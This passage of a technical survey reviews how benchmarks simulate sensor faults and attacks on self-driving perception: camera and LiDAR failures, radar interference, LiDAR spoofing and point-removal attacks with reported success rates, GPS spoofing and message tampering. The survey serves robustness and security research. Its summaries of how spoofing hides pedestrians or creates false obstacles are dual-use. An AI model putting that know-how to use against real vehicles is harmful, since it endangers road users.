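If half the elements fail, the signal therefore loses 6 decibels, or three quarters of its power. The team chose the levels for most other faults by judgement. Faults that are either present or absent, such as a crashed driver program, have no levels.

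The toolkit applies faults in bursts, which are runs of consecutive faulty frames. A crack or a patch of dirt keeps the same random pattern throughout a burst, while a transient fault gets a new pattern in every frame. Gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, can worsen from mild to extreme. The toolkit labels every faulty frame with the fault, its category, the affected part, the severity and the random seed. Other researchers can use the seed to reproduce the frame exactly, and developers of fault monitors can use the labels to measure how many faults their monitors catch and how quickly.

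Possenti and colleagues say their routines imitate the symptoms of faults without simulating the underlying physics. They have not calibrated the severity levels against measurements of damaged sensors, so "severe" does not correspond to any known amount of wear. Their Boreas examples are qualitative and show what 15 faults do to a single frame from each sensor. For five of these faults, the team picked the most visible result from 100 random patterns. Boreas includes real rain and snow, but the team left the comparison with simulated weather to future work. They advise treating the toolkit's results as evidence of how sensitive a system is to a fault, not as safety figures.

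### Altered images

Much of the camera part of the taxonomy draws on work by Francesco Secci and Andrea Ceccarelli. The extended version of their study, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020), covers a camera's lens, body, colour filter, sensor chip and image processor. They used failure mode and effects analysis to identify what could fail in each part, why, and how the failure would affect the picture.

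The analysis lists 26 kinds of failure and separates those that alter the image from those that leave no image. Some can do both. For example, ice on the lens obscures the picture, while ice in the camera body can stop the camera. The method normally also rates how likely and how serious each failure is, but Ceccarelli and Secci found no reference data to support credible ratings.

They then added simulated failures to KITTI images in 130 configurations. For dead pixels, the program sets between 1 and 500 randomly chosen pixels to black. For a missing colour filter, it turns the image grey. For scratches, dirt, ice and raindrops, it lays a picture over the original image, so the result depends heavily on the overlay used. With five different raindrop overlays, the average precision of one detector ranged from 21% to 87%, compared with 88% on clean images.

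The code that simulates a fault can also introduce an unintended one. One routine imitates a camera that fails to combine its separate red, green and blue readings, but it also doubles the width and height of the image. Four of the six detectors scored zero on these images and another crashed. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute this to the larger image size, so the scores are poor evidence of how the detectors handle the missing colour processing.

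A severity level may not transfer between cameras. For example, 200 dead pixels cover 0.3% of the 384 × 160 image from a simulated camera that Ceccarelli and Secci also used, but only 0.004% of a Boreas image, which has about five million pixels. Possenti and colleagues draw dead pixels as clusters that grow with the resolution. This keeps them visible in the figures, but real dead pixels are usually isolated.

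### Blank and frozen cameras

When a camera stops working, the driving software may receive black images, no images or repeated copies of the last good image. Ceccarelli and Secci excluded failures that produce no image from their detector tests, although their lowest brightness setting produces a black image. In the toolkit, a camera whose driver program crashes repeats its last good image, while a LiDAR or radar with the same fault delivers an empty scan. A separate LiDAR routine simulates a fault in the timing and control electronics by repeating the last good scan.

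In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues remove one camera at a time to represent a covered or damaged camera. They also test removing every camera except the front one, which partly represents patrol and delivery robots that carry only a front camera. To simulate a frozen sensor, they replace selected frames with the previous frame. They report that a bad connection or too little cable bandwidth can, in rare cases, freeze a real sensor's data for more than a minute.

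### Missing and false LiDAR points

Each laser in a spinning LiDAR scans one ring around the car. To imitate missing beams, Kong and colleagues delete every point from 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 rings in a nuScenes scan, chosen at random. They attribute the loss to dust and insects that stick to the sensor until someone cleans it. *DSRC* (2024), a paper on vehicles that share LiDAR data, also deletes random beams, but attributes the loss to interference, the target's surface or the sensor's limits.

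If the sensor's outer window stays still while the lasers turn inside it, a dead insect on the window blocks a patch of neighbouring directions and leaves the rest of each ring intact. Deleting whole rings is closer to the effect of individual lasers failing. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) has separate routines for deleting scattered points, whole layers and local clusters. Deleting local clusters most resembles the effect of dirt.

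Yu and colleagues reduce the LiDAR's field of view by keeping only points whose angle around the car is within 60 or 90 degrees of straight ahead. They also test a LiDAR that returns no points, which they attribute to a hardware malfunction. The narrower views instead reflect differences in equipment, since some production cars carry only a forward-facing LiDAR, while the cars that record datasets usually scan in every direction. A low score on the narrower views may therefore mean that a detector doesn't suit another vehicle's equipment, even when nothing is broken.

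Incomplete echo is the loss of points on objects that return too little laser light. Yu and colleagues show a real scan from a rainy day in which a black car has almost no points and the white car beside it has a normal number. Their program gives each labelled object a 50% chance of losing all its points. The version by Kong and colleagues removes 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on vehicles and bicycles. Both programs use labels to find the objects, without checking how dark they are. The toolkit instead discards a fixed share of the weakest returns in each frame. This is closer to the cause, and it also affects the road and buildings.

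Crosstalk between LiDARs happens when one sensor detects another's pulse and processes it as an echo of its own. The pulse can arrive directly or after bouncing off a surface. If it arrives 300 nanoseconds after the sensor fired, the sensor reports a point 45 metres away, where there may be nothing. Two ordinary LiDARs close together are enough to cause crosstalk, though an attacker could also send such pulses deliberately.

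To simulate crosstalk, Kong and colleagues choose random points and move each by a large random distance. A real pulse from another sensor changes the measured distance along a beam, but this program can also move a point sideways, to a direction where no beam was pointed. They note that real crosstalk tends to put false points in the area between the two sensors, yet their random choice spreads them over the whole scan.

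The amount of simulated crosstalk also varies. At the heaviest level, Kong and colleagues move 1% of the points in KITTI scans and 12% in nuScenes scans. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) moves at most 2%. Heavy crosstalk on nuScenes can therefore produce six times as many false points in the first benchmark as in the second.

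### Misaligned sensors and late data

Software that combines camera images with LiDAR scans uses stored values for the camera's position and direction relative to the LiDAR. A program can simulate a misaligned sensor by changing these values and leaving the images and scans alone. Yu and colleagues turn each camera by 1 to 5 degrees and shift it by 0.5 to 1 centimetre. The rotation matters much more. For an object 30 metres away, a 1-degree turn produces an error of about 52 centimetres and a 5-degree turn about 2.6 metres, while a 1-centimetre shift adds only about a centimetre.

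Late data causes a similar mismatch when the car is moving. For a stationary object, the error is the car's speed *v* multiplied by the delay Δ*t*:

$$\Delta x = v\,\Delta t$$

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) towards a parked lorry, and its camera image is 0.2 seconds late. The image shows the lorry 40 metres away, but the car has since moved 3 metres, so the LiDAR measures 37 metres. If the lorry were driving towards the car at the same speed, the difference would be 6 metres.

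The delay also shifts objects sideways in the image. For example, a pedestrian might be standing on the pavement, 4 metres to the side of the car's path. The late image shows them 10 metres ahead, at an angle of about 22 degrees, but the LiDAR now detects them 7 metres ahead, at about 30 degrees. Software that matches LiDAR points to pixels would place the pedestrian's points about 8 degrees away from the pedestrian in the image and might match those points to a wall.

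The toolkit simulates late data by replacing the current frame with an earlier one. The frame rates of the sensors determine the delay, so the same severity level produces a larger error for radar:

| Severity | Frames late | Camera or LiDAR delay | Error at 15 m/s | Radar delay | Error at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 0.25 s | 3.75 m |
| Moderate | 2 | 0.2 s | 3 m | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
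| Severe | 4 | 0.4 s | 6 m | 1 s | 15 m |
| Extreme | 8 | 0.8 s | 12 m | 2 s | 30 m |

These errors arise when the software treats the frames as simultaneous. If a late image carries the correct timestamp, the software can use the car's speed to correct for the 3 metres. With a wrong timestamp, it lacks the information to make this correction. A benchmark that swaps frames should therefore specify which timestamp the software receives.

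### Imitating a symptom or modelling its cause

Ceccarelli and Secci used one blurring routine to simulate two camera failures, an out-of-focus lens and a broken vibration-reduction mechanism. The routine can show how a detector handles blur, but not how the blur develops over time or what else goes wrong with it.

Modelling the physical cause of a fault can make the simulation more realistic, as an ageing laser shows. The power of a LiDAR echo falls with the square of the distance, so a laser at half power can detect a given surface only up to 1/√2, or about 71%, of the original distance. A sensor that could detect a dark car at 120 metres when new would now detect it only up to about 85 metres. Deleting 30% of all points at random to imitate the ageing removes many points from nearby objects, which would still return a strong echo. It also leaves some points on a dark car at 100 metres,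 where the real sensor would not detect the car at all.

The stage at which a program adds a fault also affects what the test assumes. Possenti and colleagues add camera faults after the image processor has finished, which lets the toolkit work with ordinary recordings. But some cameras detect and repair dead pixels before they deliver the image, so a test that adds black pixels to the final image assumes that the repair failed or that the camera has no repair function.

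### Blackouts, freezes and slow drift

A blackout is easy to detect, since a simple program can check whether every pixel is black. Driving without the missing view is harder, so a blackout mainly tests how well the system uses its other sensors or stops safely.

A frozen image still looks valid, so it tests whether the system can detect the fault. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot identify the image as old. A monitor can check whether the image changes as the car moves, but this does not help when the car is waiting at a red light, because a working camera would also show a nearly still scene. The monitor can also compare successive frames. An exact copy is suspicious even when the car is stopped, because random noise makes a real camera's images of a still scene slightly different.

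During slow drift, the images keep changing and each sensor seems to work normally on its own. If a camera gradually turns on its mount, the only sign is a growing disagreement with the LiDAR or radar. Possenti and colleagues recommend checks between sensors for such calibration faults, and checks of timestamps and frame order for software faults. A drift test measures how large the error becomes before the system responds. The toolkit can raise some gradual faults through its four levels within one recording, but real wear may take months. A monitor might also detect the step between two levels more easily than a steady change.

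### Faults that persist or share a cause

Some benchmarks decide separately for each frame whether a fault occurs. This can produce the right number of bad frames in an unrealistic order. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues), a benchmark of simultaneous camera and LiDAR faults, compares a "camera crash" with "frame lost". At the lightest level, both remove about a third of the images, but the crash removes two of the six cameras continuously, while "frame lost" drops frames at random with a probability of one third.

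If the random draws are independent, a particular camera has a (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729, chance of missing six labelled frames in a row (three seconds of nuScenes data), while a crashed camera always misses them. Software that remembers objects from earlier frames could fill most of the short gaps, but it would lose track of a cyclist who enters the crashed camera's view. This difference has little effect on the detection scores. Across the levels, the resilience rate of each of the six detectors differs by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two faults.

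The same problem affects frozen frames. Suppose a program freezes half the frames in a 20-second recording at 10 frames a second. If it picks the frames independently, the chance that an image is at least a second old is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If it freezes them in one continuous run, the image is 10 seconds old by the end, and a car travelling at 15 metres a second has moved 150 metres since it was taken. Yu and colleagues include both patterns.

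Random draws can also make a permanent fault look intermittent. *MSC-Bench* applies a misalignment of 1, 2 or 3 degrees with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. If the program draws again for each frame, the camera appears to move out of alignment and back within a second, whereas a bent bracket would affect every frame until someone repaired it.

Drawing each sensor's failures independently is also misleading when several sensors share a power supply, computer or clock. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each fail on 1% of drives. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of drives. If a fifth of each sensor's failures come from a shared power supply that disables both, they fail together on about 0.2% of drives, or 20 times as often. The LiDAR is then a much less dependable backup for the camera than one would conclude from testing each sensor separately.

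Yu and colleagues simulate one kind of fault at a time. The toolkit also allows only one fault per frame in each sensor's data, and it handles the three sensors independently. Hao and colleagues test six pairs of simultaneous camera and LiDAR faults, such as lost frames with incomplete echo, but they combine separate faults rather than deriving both from a common cause. FADE, a testing framework described by Possenti and colleagues, combines faults that arise from the same environmental condition. To simulate a failed power supply, a program would have to cut off every sensor on that supply at the same moment and keep them off until the power returned.

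## How electromagnetic interference, spoofing and data tampering are simulated

An attacker can choose which sensor to disturb and when, whereas a failed power supply cuts off whatever is connected to it. To simulate an attack, researchers have to model the damaged data and make assumptions about the attacker, such as how many LiDAR points the attacker can change and whether they know how the detector works. Those assumptions can affect the score as much as the simulated damage does.

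### Coloured strips in camera images

Each pixel on a typical camera chip sits behind a red, green or blue filter. Rows of red and green pixels alternate with rows of green and blue pixels. The camera sends its readings to the image processor row by row, and the processor infers the colour of each reading from its position. If interference destroys a row on the way, the next rows arrive one place too early. The processor then reads red and blue values as green, and green values as red or blue. The misread rows form a coloured strip across the picture.

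In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues imitate this misreading on ordinary recorded images. Their program selects some rows, swaps values between the colour channels as the misreading would, and rebuilds the picture. A brake light with red, green and blue values of 220, 40 and 40 becomes about 40, 130 and 40, which is green. A grey road hardly changes because its values are nearly equal in all three channels. In a real camera, the affected rows may tint the road as well, because the raw readings of a grey surface are usually unequal until the processor balances the colours.

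To check the simulation, the team used 100 photographs that other researchers had re-photographed under real interference at three strengths. They added simulated strips to the originals, matching the number and positions of the real ones, and ran 12 object detectors on both sets. Statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two sets in how much detection scores fell, but with only 12 detectors, the tests could have missed a moderate difference. The photographs also came from COCO, a general image collection, so the check did not cover driving scenes or a moving camera.

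Liao and colleagues then applied the method to 10,000 images from BDD100K, a dataset of dashboard-camera recordings. They tested three models, HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP, each of which detects vehicles and also marks the area where the car can drive. The table gives the relative drop in score, averaged over the three models:

| Severity | Strips per image | Vehicle detection, highway | Vehicle detection, city street | Drivable area, highway | Drivable area, city street |
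|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1–6 | 22% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Moderate | 7–12 | 53% | 36% | 8% | 7% |
| Severe | 13–20 | 71% | 59% | 14% | 13% |

The choice of model made little difference. At the severe level, each lost between 61% and 65% of its detection score. Liao and colleagues suggest that detection drops more on highways because models learn to focus on finer detail in cluttered city scenes. Another possible reason is that highway vehicles are often far away and cover only a few rows of the image, so one strip can hide most of a vehicle.

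The drivable-area scores fell much less, but some errors were dangerous. In one image, the model marked the oncoming lane as drivable after the attack. An error like that has little effect on a score averaged over the whole road surface.

Liao and colleagues also departed from usual benchmark practice by randomly dividing the images into four groups, one without strips and one for each severity level, so the clean and damaged scores come from different pictures. This hardly matters for a drop of 60%, but it makes small differences between weather types or times of day unreliable.

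*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate electromagnetic interference can make a LiDAR malfunction even if it has undergone strict electromagnetic compatibility testing, which checks that a device tolerates the interference it is likely to meet.

### Accidental interference between radars

Two cars' radars can interfere with each other without any fault or attacker. Most car radars transmit a signal whose frequency rises in repeated sweeps. The farther away an object is, the more the outgoing frequency has risen by the time the echo returns, so the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. If another car's radar sweeps through the same band at the same time but at a different rate, its signal briefly crosses the receiver's band and leaves a burst of noise. If the sweeps closely match in rate and timing, which happens less often, the receiver can report a ghost target,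 an object that isn't there.

The other radar has a large advantage in power because its signal travels only one way. An echo spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance, while the direct signal falls with the square. For two identical radars facing each other at distance *R*, and an object at the same distance, the ratio is

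$$\frac{P_{\text{interference}}}{P_{\text{echo}}} = \frac{4\pi R^2}{\sigma}$$

The radar cross-section *σ* measures how strongly the object reflects radio waves. For a pedestrian with a cross-section of 1 square metre at 50 metres, the direct signal is about 31,000 times as strong as the echo. Signal processing removes much of the direct signal, since the other car's sweeps rarely match the receiver's own. Any that remains adds noise, which shortens the radar's range. Sixteen times as much noise halves the detection distance, so a pedestrian detectable at 80 metres would be detected only at 40.

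An accurate simulation would add the interfering signal to the raw radar data before processing. nuScenes, like many driving datasets, stores only the processed list of radar points. A program can imitate noise by deleting weak points from this list, and it can add ghost points, but the result depends on an assumption about how well the radar's processing would have suppressed the interference.

### LiDAR spoofing within a budget

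LiDAR spoofing resembles accidental crosstalk, except that the attacker tries to control the false points. Benchmarks usually model it by adding or removing points in a scan, up to a limit that represents what the attacker's equipment can do. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) sets the limit at 200 false points, based on experiments with a real sensor. It assumes the attacker can choose the distance and direction of each point but doesn't know how the detector works.

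The positions of the false points matter as much as their number. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Their false points could cover only 8 degrees horizontally, which is about 70 centimetres at that distance. They tried a false wall and other shapes at several angles, but none produced an obstacle, so they used an optimisation program to search for positions that would mislead the detector. A standard search succeeded 30% of the time because it often got stuck on poor solutions. Combining it with broader sampling of positions raised the success rate to about 75% with 60 points.

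This experiment assumed complete knowledge of the detector and tested the optimised points on recorded data. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another car waiting at a traffic light.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested such assumptions on nine LiDARs and built a model of spoofing from their measurements. A false pulse changes only the time at which the sensor registers an echo, so a false point can move along the beam but not sideways. If the attacker wants a point at position **x**, measured from the sensor, the model places it at

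$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (e_{\text{point}} + e_{\text{frame}} + e_{\text{timing}})\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

The first error differs from point to point and is typically about 10 centimetres. The second moves the whole false shape nearer or farther from one frame to the next, by about 35 centimetres. The third occurs with LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses, and ranged from about 1.5 metres on one sensor to more than 100 metres on another. An earlier model had displaced each point about a metre forward and a metre upward on average. Sato and colleagues found that this overestimated the errors and generally made the attack seem less successful than it was.

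### What held on newer LiDARs

The 200-point limit was too low for the Velodyne VLP-16, the LiDAR used in most earlier experiments. Sato and colleagues placed more than 6,000 false points in its scans, across more than 80 degrees. Earlier studies had estimated that a realistic vehicle close in front required about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker could imitate the whole vehicle without looking for a weakness in the detector.

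The assumption that an attacker can draw a chosen shape held for only one of the seven LiDARs in this comparison, the VLP-16. Four newer models varied their pulse timing, and a fifth marked its pulses with a recognisable pattern (pulse fingerprinting). Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also prevent an attacker from predicting the timing or pattern of the pulses.

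The remaining sensor, an older model, fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance.

Varied timing scatters a false vehicle's points along their beams, but some detectors still accept the result. Sato and colleagues trained one detector design, PointPillars, on five datasets and tested how often it reported the false vehicle. The figures for varied timing average the results for the four sensors above and one more:

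| Training data | Fixed pulse timing | Varied timing, average over five sensors |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes could recognise a vehicle from as few as 10 points. This helps them detect real vehicles that are mostly hidden, and it made them harder to fool when the attack removed points, but it also made them mistake scattered false points for vehicles. A benchmark that only adds points would therefore rank the five versions very differently from one that only removes them.

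Removal attacks worked on more sensors than attacks that inject a chosen shape, because the attacker only has to destroy the real measurements. In the model by Sato and colleagues, a point's chance of disappearing is almost 100% at the centre of the affected sector and falls towards the sides. The road and walls in that sector disappear along with the target, so a benchmark that deletes only the points on one labelled car gives the attacker more precise control than the measurements support.

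The team also ran Apollo in a simulator, where it drove at 40 kilometres an hour towards a stationary car. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the car, all ten trials with each of three LiDARs ended in a collision. None did with the fingerprinting LiDAR, although the attack had hidden the car from the detector in up to 32% of single-scan tests. Software that tracks objects over time can probably keep track of a car that the detector misses in some scans, so the per-scan success rate doesn't directly predict the collision rate.

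### Spoofing at speed and distance

Earlier physical tests of LiDAR spoofing used targets moving at no more than 5 kilometres an hour, from at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended this to 60 kilometres an hour and 110 metres in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, using a closed, straight, flat road. A person drove the car while the researchers tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane from its LiDAR.

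With a newer LiDAR that varies its timing, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour, excluding reaction time. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

The 2025 work also overturned the earlier finding about fingerprinting. A new method, which assumes partial knowledge of how the sensor scans, removed at least 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector on two fingerprinting LiDARs. In the driving test at 60 kilometres an hour, it hid the pedestrian in every scan at distances above 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of scans even without an attack. If success means that the pedestrian goes undetected, the attack had no measurable effect at that distance.

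The attack added false points to the data from an older LiDAR with predictable timing while the car was moving at speed. The average number of added points rose from about 250 when the car was 50 to 60 metres from the false wall to about 1,000 at 20 to 30 metres. A benchmark that allows the same number of added points at every distance does not reproduce this increase.

The team also tested a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. It hit an inflatable car at only 5 kilometres an hour when the attack hid the car, and at 15 kilometres an hour it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The vehicle carried an older LiDAR, and no test combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and driving software in control. The experiments also did not cover the private LiDAR designs of robotaxi companies, which may have their own protection.

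Removal leaves a conspicuous patch of random points, which Sato and colleagues expect software to detect easily. The car can then slow down, but recovering the missing parts of the scene, such as a pedestrian, is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the jammed point cloud as close to random noise, with no structure left from which to recover the original shapes.

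### False positions

*SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, calls satellite-position spoofing more mature than other kinds of sensor spoofing. The simplest simulation adds an offset to the recorded coordinates. A 2-metre sideways offset is enough to put a car across a lane line, since a 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 centimetres on each side.

This model assumes complete control over the reported position. In practice, the false signal has to compete with real satellite signals, and the resulting position has to agree with the car's other sensors. A 2-metre sideways jump within a tenth of a second implies a sideways speed of 20 metres a second, which the car's motion sensors would contradict. A benchmark that tests only sudden jumps may therefore overestimate how well a monitor would detect a gradual error.

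Many self-driving cars also locate themselves by matching LiDAR scans to earlier scans or a map, so false LiDAR points can shift the estimated position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks of this type often failed in cities and indoors, where many real features help the matching. The researchers' new attack succeeded more often there, but they also found that motion sensors alone could reveal it and limit the position error. An object-detection benchmark could miss this failure because every real object might still appear in the scan.

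### Changed, replayed, delayed and deleted messages

Data tampering happens after the sensor has done its work, so the laws of optics no longer limit the attacker. A program can simulate it in four ways:

- It can change a value, for example by moving a pedestrian in the object list from the road to the pavement.
- It can replay an old message, such as an image of an empty crossing.
- It can delay a message, so that the software receives a correct position too late.
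- It can delete a message, such as a command to brake.

Replayed and delayed messages resemble the frozen and late frames of a faulty sensor, but an attacker might also alter the timestamp. An authentication code lets the receiver reject a changed message, but an exact copy of an old message carries a valid code, so the receiver must also check a counter or the time. A benchmark that changes data without modelling these checks assumes that the attacker has already passed them.

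*Attack Data Generation Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (Lauinger, Finkenzeller and colleagues) describes a program that injects, modifies or removes data in existing recordings, on a virtual network and in sensor data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The program has no separate category for replay or delay. In one demonstration, a repeated offset in the satellite-based position made a simulated car leave its path. In another, a flood of network packets raised the traffic to 197 packets per interval, above an alarm threshold of 128. A third blurred or blackened camera images, and an existing tampering detector correctly classified 95% of 66 frames with blurring and 92% with blackening.

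These results show that developers can use the program's data to test alarms. However, a flood well above a preset threshold and a black image are both easy to detect, so they are weak tests of whether an alarm would catch an attacker who makes small, plausible changes. Lauinger and colleagues deliberately do not specify how an attacker would gain access. The *RoboDriveVLM* benchmark also corrupts the text prompt for planners that take written instructions.

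AVP-Dataset records an attack made from outside the vehicle, rather than direct tampering with its data. Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, blinded the depth camera of a 39-centimetre model car with light while it drove and braked for obstacles. The dataset has 88,976 samples, about half of them from the attack. They contain the car's speed, steering, throttle and distance to obstacles but no images, so a monitor trained on them has to recognise the attack from the car's behaviour.

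The best of seven classifiers labelled 84% of samples correctly. It caught 89% of the attack samples, and about one in five of its alarms was false. A further experiment reportedly had no missed attacks and false alarms on only 4% of normal samples, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The test set in that experiment also had more than three times as many attack samples as normal ones, although the method was supposed to keep the two balanced. Monitoring behaviour doesn't depend on the type of attack, but it can detect an attack only once it has begun to affect how the car drives.

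### Random noise and chosen targets

Some benchmarks count random noise added to sensor data as an attack. This can mislead, as an experiment by Cao and colleagues shows. With the same spoofing equipment, unplanned patterns never produced a false obstacle, while optimised points did so about three quarters of the time. A test with random points would have made the detector look safe.

*Safety2Drive* allows a wider comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety2Drive*, applied random noise and optimised changes to the same two detectors in simulated traffic. The figures below are average precision for cars, averaged over the six scenarios that both tests share:

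| Change to the data | LiDAR detector | Camera detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Random noise, three types | 0.45–0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Optimised changes, two methods | 0.16 | 0.37–0.61 |

The LiDAR detector kept most of its score under random noise but lost about three quarters of it under optimised changes. The camera detector did not show this pattern, and one optimised method lowered its score less than any of the random noise did. Li and colleagues did not match the strength of the noise and the optimised changes, so the camera noise may have been much stronger. A fair comparison would limit the noise and the optimised changes to the same total change.

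An attacker can also choose when to damage the data. Suppose a 20-second recording has 200 frames, and a pedestrian steps into the road during 10 of them. A program that damages 10 random frames will hit, on average, 0.5 of those 10 frames, while an attacker who waits for the pedestrian can damage all of them. If the benchmark averages a score over all frames, either attack can lower it by at most 5%, but only the timed attack is likely to hide the pedestrian long enough to cause a collision.

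Tests can also give the attacker too much power. The works above differ widely in what they assume:

| Work | Where the change enters | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | The camera's signal path | Physical proximity, but no knowledge of the detector |
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | The LiDAR's receiver | Control of up to 200 points, but no knowledge of the detector |
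| Cao and colleagues | The LiDAR's receiver | Control of the false points and full knowledge of the detector |
| Abrar and Hariri | The depth camera's optics | A line of sight, but no access to data |
| Lauinger and colleagues | Stored or transmitted data | Direct access to the data |
| Li and colleagues, optimised changes | Images and point clouds inside the software | Direct access to the data and knowledge of the detector |

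An attacker who can rewrite every pixel inside the car's computer might also be able to delete the object list or interfere with the brakes. A low score under unlimited pixel changes therefore shows a weakness in the detector, but not necessarily the easiest way to cause a crash. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing individual pixels is not feasible in the physical world. They also tested patterns placed on objects in the simulator, which have to work from changing angles and distances. Over eight scenarios, the patterns lowered the camera detector's average precision from 0.90 to 0.72 and 0.74, while the two kinds of direct pixel change lowered it to 0.53 and 0.34.

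Similarly, a program can place any number of points anywhere in a LiDAR scan, but a real attacker can only move points along the beams, within a limited sector, and with errors that depend on the sensor. When Sato and colleagues tried to add as many false points as possible to the newer LiDARs, the totals ranged from 28 on one to more than 19,000 on another. The low figure was partly due to test equipment that did not suit that sensor, so a better-prepared attacker might be able to add more.

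## Object detection on corrupted recordings

Since 2023, several groups have released corrupted versions of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset and run existing object detectors on them. They agree that the accuracy of a detector combining LiDAR and cameras drops far more when it loses the LiDAR than when it loses the cameras. They often disagree on how much a particular corruption reduces accuracy, partly because they can use the same name, such as "snow", for very different amounts of damage.

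### The main benchmarks

Dong and colleagues established the usual approach in 2023 with 27 corruptions in five groups: weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment. The object group changes individual road users, for example deleting some of a car's LiDAR points or distorting its shape. The team applied the corruptions to three datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C includes only 24 of the corruptions, because KITTI has no timestamps or vehicle positions and labels only objects in front of the car.

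| Work | Benchmark | Damaged data | Corruptions | Severity levels | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI-C, nuScenes-C, Waymo-C | LiDAR and camera | 27 | 5 | 24 detectors |
| Kong and colleagues | Robo3D | LiDAR | 8 | 3 | 34 detectors and segmentation models |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | MultiCorrupt | LiDAR and camera | 10 | 3 | 5 detectors |
| Hao and colleagues | MSC-Bench | LiDAR and camera | 16 | 3 | 6 detectors and 4 map-building models |

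MSC-Bench (2025) has 16 corruptions, ten of them single and six that pair a camera fault with a LiDAR fault. Yu and colleagues focused on sensor faults in 2023, and their program generates a corrupted dataset called nuScenes-R. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) tested seven sensor-fusion systems on 11 corruptions, and all seven did poorly in fog.

The name nuScenes-C refers to more than one dataset. The original has 27 corruptions. Kong and colleagues use the name for a set with eight LiDAR corruptions, and *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* uses it for a set with eight camera corruptions. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) also reports weather results under this name, but its set includes night, which is not one of the original corruptions.

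The same detector can score very differently on the two versions of nuScenes-C. BEVFusion, which combines LiDAR and cameras, averages 62.8 mAP in snow on the original version, by Dong and colleagues, and 28.8 on the later one, by Zhang and colleagues. Its scores on undamaged data are much closer, at 68.5 and 66.9. The original simulates individual snowflakes at snowfall rates of up to about 7 millimetres an hour, while the later version deletes and shifts LiDAR points at random and adds false ones. In the rest of this section, nuScenes-C means the original version unless stated otherwise.

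### Which corruptions cost most

The table shows some of the results on nuScenes-C, as mAP averaged over five severity levels. A dash marks a corruption that does not apply to the detector.

| Corruption | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFormer (cameras) | TransFusion (both) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
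| Random noise in images | – | 15.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Random noise in LiDAR positions | 45.8 | – | 55.1 | 60.6 |
| Part of the LiDAR's view lost | 20.8 | – | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| Motion compensation error | 11.0 | – | 9.0 | 27.6 |
| Fast-moving objects | 44.3 | 20.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| One sensor's data late | – | – | 43.7 | 49.0 |

The two most damaging corruptions for the LiDAR and combined detectors distort or remove large parts of the point cloud. One of them affects motion compensation, a normal processing step. The car moves while the LiDAR is scanning, so software uses the car's recorded motion to shift all the points into a common frame. The corruption adds small random errors to the recorded position and heading. A heading error of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, more than the strictest nuScenes matching distance of 0.5 metres.

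Dong and colleagues conclude that motion corruptions are the most harmful group. This conclusion depends heavily on the results for motion compensation, since motion blur in the images lowers BEVFusion's score by only about 5%.

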